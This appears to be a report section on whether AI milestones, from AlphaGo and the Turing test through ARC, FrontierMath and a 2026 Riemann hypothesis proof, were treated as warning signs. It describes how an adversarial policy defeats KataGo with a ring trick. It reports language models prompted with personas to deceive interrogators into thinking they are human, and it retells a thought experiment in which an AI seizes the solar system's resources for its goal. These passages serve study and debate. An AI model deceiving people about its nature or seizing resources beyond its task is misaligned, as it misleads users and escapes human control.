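Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 world titles, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0, according to The Korea Herald's *Reality check*. They played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, and AlphaGo won 4–1, losing the fourth game. In May 2017 an improved version of it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, 3–0.

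In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It began with random play and a single network that both suggested moves and estimated who would win. The search looked ahead from each position and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who had won, which improved the next round of searching. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. McCarthy had wanted programs to win through better ideas rather than more computation, and AlphaGo Zero did, at least during play. *AlphaGo에서 AlphaStar까지, 그간의 기술 변화와 정책 동향* (추, 2019), a talk on AlphaGo's successive versions, reports that it used four of Google's AI chips in a match, down from 48 against Lee. In December 2017 DeepMind showed that a more general version,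 AlphaZero, could also teach itself chess and shogi (Japanese chess) to a level above the best existing programs.

### Who had called Go a sign of anything more

Hut had only forecast a date. The New York Times reporter wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a Go champion would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Fotland said in the same article that a program would have to "play smart like a person". In The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), he expected a strong Go program to teach us more than a chess program would about making computers think like people. None of these claims about what the task requires came with a promise to do anything.

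Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that people had named Go as something we would see shortly before AGI arrived. When one reader asked who had said so, another replied that Go had been on his own list and that AI's victory at the game had made him "far more worried". He did respond to a warning sign he had chosen in advance, although he made it public only after the event.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo came from applying fairly general techniques to Go, and he did not explain its win as he had Deep Blue's, by saying the game was easier than it looked. He concluded that existing methods would probably go further towards general intelligence than he had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain's learning abilities, because he would have expected them to be hardest to match at Go.

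The opposing view is that AlphaGo's human designers deserve the credit, because they chose the problem, designed the networks and supplied the training games. On this view, the win is better evidence of what DeepMind's engineers can do than of what machines can do. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who later refused to count Go as a warning sign, argued roughly this. The objection is too broad, because it would also apply to the first machine with general intelligence, if there is one, which people will also have designed. A narrower and more useful version would depend on how much of the skill people had to put in by hand.

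AlphaGo Zero appeared within days of Yudkowsky's essay and provided a fair test of that narrower version. If AlphaGo's strength had come mainly from human knowledge of Go, removing the human games should have made it weaker. Instead it became much stronger, and AlphaZero then mastered two other games with the same algorithm. Yudkowsky was right about the techniques, but the designers still had to give AlphaZero the exact rules, a clear definition of winning, and a simulator in which it could easily play millions of games. Few problems outside games come with all of these. AlphaGo was therefore better evidence of progress towards general AI than Deep Blue had been, but it was not much evidence that general AI was close.

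### Beating the programs that beat the champions

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which described an unexpected weakness in KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's methods and plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent only to exploit KataGo's mistakes, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of the program. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

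The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. People can learn to do this. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. In 2024 members of the same group tested three defences, including training KataGo on the attack and replacing its type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still beat all three defended programs in most games.

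The ring trick exposes a failure to recognize whether a group of stones is alive or dead, a human skill that the 1997 article had said a champion program would need. A program can evidently beat every champion while judging some groups worse than an amateur does. A win at Go was therefore poor evidence that a program understood the game as humans do.

Even so, AlphaGo met the trigger. Hut had asked when a computer would beat humans at Go, and AlphaGo did so under ordinary match conditions. Nobody had required the machine to withstand an opponent trained for millions of games on its weaknesses, so anyone who now says the trigger was never met is changing the condition after the fact. The comparison with people is also uneven, because no one can stop Lee Sedol from learning while they practise against him a million times, and Lee would probably not fall for the same trick fourteen times. If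 a trigger is meant to show that a system is *reliable*, its author should say in advance whether opponents may search for weaknesses.

### South Korea and China respond

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI over five years (GovInsider, *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*). The plan included a new research institute set up by private companies. In August the government added a 768-billion-won AI project.

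Officials were already well into planning the five-year programme, which they couldn't have designed in two days. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* describes the science ministry speeding up its plans for the institute on 14 March, while the match was still going on. The previous December, the president's science advisory council had received a study of the country's competitiveness in AI, *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*, by 오, 윤 and colleagues (2015). The increase in spending was also smaller than the headline sum suggests. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, 이, a researcher at the state's science-planning institute, calculated that existing trends would have brought spending to 744 billion won by 2020. Only about 260 billion won was new, and some applicants were relabelling old projects as AI.

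The match did make a difference, though. The same paper says the government drew up the strategy because the match had raised public interest in AI, and the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the same explanation. Machine learning, the approach behind AlphaGo, received less than 3 billion of the 135 billion won budgeted for AI and related fields in 2016. The match probably determined when and how prominently the government announced the money, and it may account for much of the extra quarter.

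Chinese authorities blocked the live broadcast of Ke Jie's defeat. Less than two months later, on 20 July 2017, the State Council issued its national AI plan. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Mozur (2017) reported that the plan also aimed for a domestic AI industry worth almost US$150 billion.

Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. The evidence for this is thin. Quartz traces the claim to two unnamed professors who told The New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. They had advised the government on AI, so they may well have known, but outsiders can't check. The dates rule out the simplest version, that Ke Jie's defeat prompted the plan. DigiChina's *AI Policy and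 China* reports that experts from across the Chinese bureaucracy drafted it. That would have been difficult in the eight weeks between his defeat and the plan's release. A timeline by SPRi, a South Korean software-policy institute, also lists a three-year Chinese AI plan from May 2016, a year before he lost.

Lee's defeat in March 2016 is a more plausible cause, and tens of millions of people in China watched it live. But Japan created an AI strategy council in April 2016, and the United States published a national AI research plan that October, though neither country had seen its own champion lose to AlphaGo. Governments were turning to AI anyway, and the Go matches probably helped Chinese officials get a plan they already wanted.

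Neither the South Korean nor the Chinese government had said beforehand what it would do if a machine won at Go, so neither kept or broke a promise. Both reacted mainly by trying to build more AI, not by becoming more cautious. The South Korean ministries worried chiefly about being behind, by 2.6 years on one official estimate, and evidence that rivals were ahead gave them a reason to speed up. Both governments also showed some caution. South Korea promised a second strategy on AI's social effects and published it that December, and the Chinese plan called for AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing safety by 2025.

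The proportions had changed little a decade later. On 17 March 2026, ten years to the day after the first announcement, South Korea said it would invest 10 trillion won in AI that year, as Yonhap's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund* reported. In April, to mark the anniversary of the match, the science ministry launched a forum of 42 experts to discuss AI's effects on society.

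## Conversation: the Turing test and its passing

Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could hold a conversation. Conversation looks harder to master with a narrow method than chess or Go, because the questioner can move from chess to poetry to yesterday's weather. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation in 1950, and it became the best-known trigger in AI.

### Turing's game and his forecast

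In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman answer written questions from an interrogator who can't see or hear them. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and each claims to be the person.

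Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and still lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would lose because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, which may be deliberate, since a machine that added instantly and perfectly would be easy to spot.

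He also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that a typical interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He added that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The 70% figure has caused a lot of confusion. If nobody can tell the machine from a person, the interrogator can only guess, and has a 50% chance of picking out the machine. Turing predicted only that this chance would be at most 70% by 2000, which is much easier to achieve. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a newer version of the game, also separates the forecast from the criterion.

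Turing offered the game as a substitute for a question he thought meaningless, and he didn't say what anyone should do if a machine won. Later writers made explicit the further claim that a pass would prove human-level intelligence.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Hugh Loebner offered a reward for the first program to pass the test. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes his contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991 and repeated every year. Each year's most humanlike program won a lesser prize, but by 2016 nobody had won the main one. *Human-Computer Conversation* adds that the rules controlled typing speed, so that judges couldn't identify programs by their fast answers. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, narrowly beat a program whose persona was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. David Levy, who had won the 1968 chess bet, led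 the team behind CONVERSE.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued after the first contest that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. A program posing as a marooned teenager, for example, has an excuse for knowing very little, so it can win the prize by lowering the judges' expectations.

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman used the same trick. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges would also forgive its English. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that it was the first program to pass the test. Thirty judges each held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at once, and Goostman convinced ten of them, or 33%. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%, based on Turing's forecast that judges would identify the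 machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. If one more judge had identified the program, it would have failed. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 51%.

Critics rejected the announcement within days. One was the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). Shieber replied in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing's criterion was that judges do no better than chance in a wide-ranging conversation, whereas these judges were right almost 70% of the time. A colleague who had been a judge told him that the five minutes covered both conversations, leaving perhaps four or five exchanges in each. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has. It answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed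 the subject, and it gave the same answer when he asked about an ant.

Goostman reached the number in Turing's forecast, fourteen years late and by a margin of one judge. But Shieber had already argued in a book that the forecast was so weak that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, might have fulfilled it long before. He had been criticizing short, restricted versions of the test for twenty years, so he didn't invent his objection to dismiss Goostman's result.

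The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had a financial reason to accept the result, because he had bet that a machine would pass the test by 2029. People were sending him congratulations, but Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, declined them. He complained that the persona effectively restricted the conversation and that five minutes gave a machine a good chance of fooling naive judges. In an earlier book, he had predicted that people would announce a pass too early and that he would probably help debunk their claims. His objection is unlikely to be an excuse, since he wanted the trigger to be met.

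### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil made his bet in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur. The loser's side of the $20,000 bet goes to a charity the winner chooses. They spent months agreeing on the terms, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

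1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

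These terms are far stricter than Turing's forecast, but they don't amount to moving the goalposts, because both men accepted them before any machine came close. Kapor can refuse to pay if a chatbot fools people for five minutes without changing his position, but he can't ask for ten hours if one passes the two-hour test. The two men can change the rules only by agreement, and only if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

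Each session includes at least three trials, but the published rules, which took months to negotiate, don't specify how many the computer must pass. This matters because even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes lose on the rankings by chance. The committee would have to set the number, preferably before seeing any results.

Kurzweil's bet is still open. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about it in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 forecasters have together given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

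### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released the first results in which a machine passed the standard three-party test. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), also includes a longer replication.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in studies. Everyone played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. In each game, the interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

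The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. All the language models received some recent news and the same instructions as human players, and were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. For some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after testing five prompts and seven models.

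The table gives the share of games in which interrogators judged the AI system to be the human. The last column comes from the replication, in which 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
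| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa's overall rate was 56%.

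ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. A machine passes if they do no better than chance, which would also happen if they were bored and clicking at random. They identified ELIZA correctly in 77% of five-minute games, so they were paying attention and the game could reveal a bad imitator. In the Goostman dispute, Shieber was nearly right about how weak Turing's forecast was, since a program from the 1960s came within seven percentage points of fulfilling it. GPT-4.5 *without* the persona did fulfil it, since interrogators identified it only 64% of the time, even though the students could reliably tell it from a person.

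The dependence on a persona raises the question of who passed, the model or the people who wrote its instructions. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that without any, a language model would identify itself as an AI. They also argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. This is a good reply to anyone who compares GPT-4.5 with Goostman, but it doesn't settle who passed. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out how to do so.

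### Longer games, and a test in Finnish

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, did work out how to imitate a person. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the imitator's prompt. It wrote that the imitator should give short answers with small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and that the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

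Researchers ran a Turing test in Finland in May 2026, after registering a prediction that the model would fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Yet of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count either way. In 23 rounds the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two.

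The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, because players were also answering someone else's. The games were therefore a smaller step towards the two hours of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet than their length suggests. The sample is also small, and its margin of error doesn't rule out judges being right about two times in three. Jones and Bergen's replication is better evidence that more questioning doesn't help judges identify the machine, because its median conversation had 22 messages in fifteen minutes. LLaMa did as well there as in the short games, and GPT-5 still beat the humans slightly.

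Kapor bet against the machine because he believed computers don't understand subtle human experiences and emotions. In the San Diego games, questions about human experience were among the least effective ways of identifying the machine, presumably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. The Finnish judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, so Kapor may not be entirely wrong. No published test comes close to his conditions, which require carefully chosen judges who each have two hours with each candidate.

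### Why the pass changed few minds

It is hard to find a researcher who announced a change of mind because of the San Diego result. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, says the field had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post about the result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, asked for further conditions before anyone called it a pass. Bergen himself said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

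Some of this is consistent with what people had said before. John Searle had argued since 1980 that a machine could imitate understanding without having any, so a machine passing the test did not contradict his view. Someone who agreed with Shieber in 2014 that five minutes is too short can still say so. But a person who accepted the five-minute test until a machine passed it, and only then asked for an hour, would be moving the goalposts.

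Bergen's reinterpretation is harder to judge because he offered it after an AI had passed the test, but he has evidence for it. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and sums, but only 12% of the San Diego games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Some interrogators correctly picked the human because that witness didn't know something. Others judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. A test is a poor measure of intelligence if ignorance and rudeness help you pass, and even people who hoped for the opposite result could accept that.

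The AI effect also appears within the Turing test. Interrogators have stopped asking about arithmetic and chess because they know machines are good at them. They now ask about personality and humour, which they think of as human, but the models still passed. Turing's forecast about what machines would do came true about 25 years late. He also expected the way people talk about machines to change, but anyone who says that machines think can still expect an argument.

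The timing explains part of the silence. By March 2025, ChatGPT had been available for more than two years, and hundreds of millions of people had talked to it. Evidence you already expect shouldn't change your beliefs much. Most of those who were going to change their minds about conversation had done so in 2023, when Hofstadter reversed his view.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both had thought machines as capable as people were a long way off, and in spring 2023 they said publicly that they had been wrong.

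Hinton told The New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He soon gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He named two causes for the change, and the first was close to a trigger in the sense used here. He told Wired that he had been saying for years that it would be a long time before an AI could explain why a joke was funny, and then Google's language model PaLM explained one he had just made up. The second cause was a comparison with the brain. Language models held far more general knowledge than any person while using far fewer connections, and copies of a model could pool what they learned almost instantly. Hinton had assumed that making networks more like brains would make them better, but he now suspected that the networks already learned in a better way than brains do.

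Digital networks had been easy to copy for decades, so that part of the argument wasn't new in 2023. The language models added evidence that such networks could learn enough for the copying to matter.

Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He had not signed an open letter in March asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he argued that if Americans stopped, China wouldn't.

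Bengio did sign the March letter. On his blog in April he wrote that the systems in question passed the Turing test, and that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but like Hinton he shortened his estimate to roughly 5 to 20 years. That July he testified to the US Senate about the risks. He then redirected his research towards safety, chaired an international scientific report on it, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

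Bengio came closest to treating the Turing test as a reason to act. He hadn't promised in advance to do so, and by a strict reading he acted too soon. *Who are you?* notes that in a later two-party version, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human players. But he was responding to the speed of progress as much as to the level it had reached, and within two years a model beat human witnesses in the stricter three-party game. If he had waited for that experiment, he would have lost those two years and learned little he didn't already expect.

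LeCun saw the same systems and kept his view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. In 2020 he had warned against unrealistic expectations of GPT-3, so fluent conversation had never been his warning sign.

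## Language and reasoning benchmarks

People can argue for years about whether the judges in a Turing test had enough time or asked good questions. A benchmark avoids most of that argument because it is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so anyone can compare a machine's score with the human score. In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a benchmark to replace the Turing test.

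### The trophy and the suitcase

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" obviously refers to the trophy. If you change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains an early example. You can't tell from the grammar what "it" refers to. You seem to need to know how objects fit inside containers, and Levesque thought a machine would need this kind of common sense to answer reliably.

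*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's design also guards against shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about only one sentence in each pair, so it would average 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they rule out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print.

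Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms describes a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, on which a recent result had been 50–60%, and felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in that time. Yudkowsky thought the silence was revealing, because anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have a list ready of what will be impossible in two.

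The table shows how scores rose. The 57.1% figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the other results come from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | Result | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Little better than chance | A contest at an AI conference |
| 2018 | 57.1% | The standard collection of 285 sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | The first 273 of those sentences |
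| June 2019 | 89.0% | A version included in the GLUE benchmark |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The first 273 sentences |

Yudkowsky didn't date the panel, but he wrote in October 2017 that the forecast had a year left, so its deadline was around the end of 2018. The forecast was correct, but the first score above 80% came only about half a year after the deadline. Anyone who concluded from the forecast that the schemas would stay hard for machines for a decade would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky also mentioned a paper from soon after the panel with scores of up to 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 figure unless the two used different questions.

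### How the authors explained the defeat

Kocijan's co-authors include Ernest Davis, who had defended the deeper point behind Hofstadter's chess prediction, and Leora Morgenstern. Both had worked on the challenge with Levesque. The group concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They had believed that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas would also know much more, and they openly said that this was wrong.

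They had also assumed that good schemas would be easy to write and to check. Davis could write only about three an hour. The rule against word association was vague, because it didn't specify which body of text to check for words that appear together. A model trained on enormous amounts of text can pick up associations that the person writing a schema would never notice.

Several people had warned the test's creators. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would lead very smart engineers to find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a bright graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues reached 72.5%. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether success at the schemas alone would convince them that a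 system was intelligent. He was in effect asking them to commit to a response years before any system succeeded.

These warnings make it hard to argue that the authors changed their standard after machines met it. Hofstadter's objection was on record eight years before machines succeeded, so nobody invented it to explain away their success. In this report's terms, Winograd schemas were a poor proxy, and the authors openly dropped them and explained why. Others were slower to drop them, and Oren Etzioni still cited them when he wrote about warning signs in 2020.

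The authors may have been too hard on their test, though. Deep Blue's method led to little outside chess, whereas the general approach that beat the schemas led to ChatGPT three years later. That approach was to train a large network on a great deal of ordinary text and then adjust it with examples of the task. The 90.1% score was poor evidence that the winning model had common sense, but fairly good evidence that its method would work well beyond the test.

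### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined nine language tasks into one average score. Alex Wang, Samuel Bowman and colleagues released it in April 2018. The tasks included one based on Winograd schemas and others such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. Human volunteers averaged about 87 out of 100. Google's model BERT reached about 80 in October 2018, and by the summer of 2019 the best systems had passed the human score.

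In May 2019, the same group announced SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks, saying that scores on GLUE were getting so high that it had little room left to measure progress. The human average on SuperGLUE was 89.8, and a BERT-based system initially scored around 70. Google's T5 reached 88.9 in October 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score with 90.3 in January 2021.

GLUE presented its benchmark as a tool for measuring and comparing systems. SuperGLUE went slightly further and predicted that significant progress would require substantial innovations, for example in learning from few examples. T5 cast some doubt on that prediction by coming close to the human score within months, largely through a bigger network and more text. Neither paper committed anyone to act once a machine passed that score.

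Benchmark makers replace a test when it can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. They can do this and still accept whatever they had said a high score would mean. They move the goalposts only if they take that meaning back without a good reason, so replacing GLUE with SuperGLUE didn't move them. Someone who had promised to worry once machines passed GLUE would still be bound by that promise after SuperGLUE came out.

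### ARC and its later versions

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted to change what benchmarks measured. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can train a system to almost any level of skill if they have enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

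The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power.

In 2019, Chollet wrote that a machine that solved ARC at human level could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally need humanlike intelligence. When o3 came close to that level, he called it an important advance but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Either o3 had not really reached human level on ARC, or his 2019 claim was too strong.

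ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in March 2025. Saturation was one reason, but the organisers also had two complaints about the hidden puzzles. Simple brute-force search could solve many of them. Contestants had also received thousands of scores on the same 100 puzzles over the years, and each score leaked a little information about them. The organisers published both complaints in early December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced o3's results, so they can't have invented them to play down those results.

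In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed on the new version, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24%. By March 2026, The Decoder was calling both versions effectively saturated, largely because developers had built software around the models to help them solve the puzzles.

The third version replaced the grid puzzles with the unfamiliar interactive games described earlier. People could solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software.

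ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the foundation had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. That protects it from the charge of changing its standard after the fact. But the foundation had also presented scores below 1% as evidence that machines were far from human adaptability, so by Bayes' rule a score near 100% is evidence that they have come closer. The foundation accepts this, calling Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

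It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to need many more actions than people to finish a level, even in games they could solve. Before the launch, it had tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they took to finish each level. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

After o3's result, Chollet had also said that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single score can meet this condition, and it is hard to say when people should stop trying to create such tasks. But the condition does matter for ARC Prize's next benchmarks. The foundation is considering some for open-ended innovation and for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and neither is easy for ordinary people. If it can still find tasks that are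 easy for people but defeat the best models, those would be the more natural next test. Otherwise, Chollet's condition is close to being met, and he should say so.

### FrontierMath, and what a score obliges anyone to do

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

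One contributor told Scientific American that, to prevent leaks, the problem writers had signed confidentiality agreements and given up publishing the new results behind their questions. The contributor also said that the next phase had begun and dealt with significant open problems, which have no known answers to leak. The contributor answered "Not at all" when asked whether an AI breakthrough in mathematics was a worrying prospect.

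All of these benchmarks have a precise trigger but no promised response. An outsider can look up the day a machine reached 90% on the Winograd schemas or 97.6% on Tier 4, which isn't possible for "really understands chess". The makers usually announce that the test is saturated and build a harder one. That is a sensible way to run a measuring programme, but it leaves everyone else free to decide afterwards how much the score matters. With a bet, like the one between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad, people can at least tell who was wrong.

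Prize money is the only response to a high score that benchmark makers promise. ARC Prize's 2026 contests offer $2 million. A prize encourages developers to reach a high score sooner, whereas someone who regards that score as a warning might want developers to slow down when they reach it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by comparing the actual number of primes up to $n$ with the number expected if each whole number $x$ had a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the two numbers differ by at most about $\sqrt{n}$. The proof consists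 of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

Some people regarded a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign, though nobody had set the problem as a benchmark. In a post reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

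Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, is the clearest example of someone who named this proof as a warning sign. At a workshop in October 2024, he said he wouldn't want to meet an AI capable of proving it, and that if one ever did, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Scientific American printed the remark in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* before the proof appeared.

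Other examples are harder to find. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as a second example, but found on checking that it was about a different problem, P versus NP. That problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Riemann hypothesis has a long history in AI safety, but mostly in a thought experiment possibly due to Marvin Minsky. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes the scenario, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Nick Bostrom retold the story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The danger in it comes from a badly chosen goal, and the story doesn't imply that an AI is dangerous just because it can find a proof.

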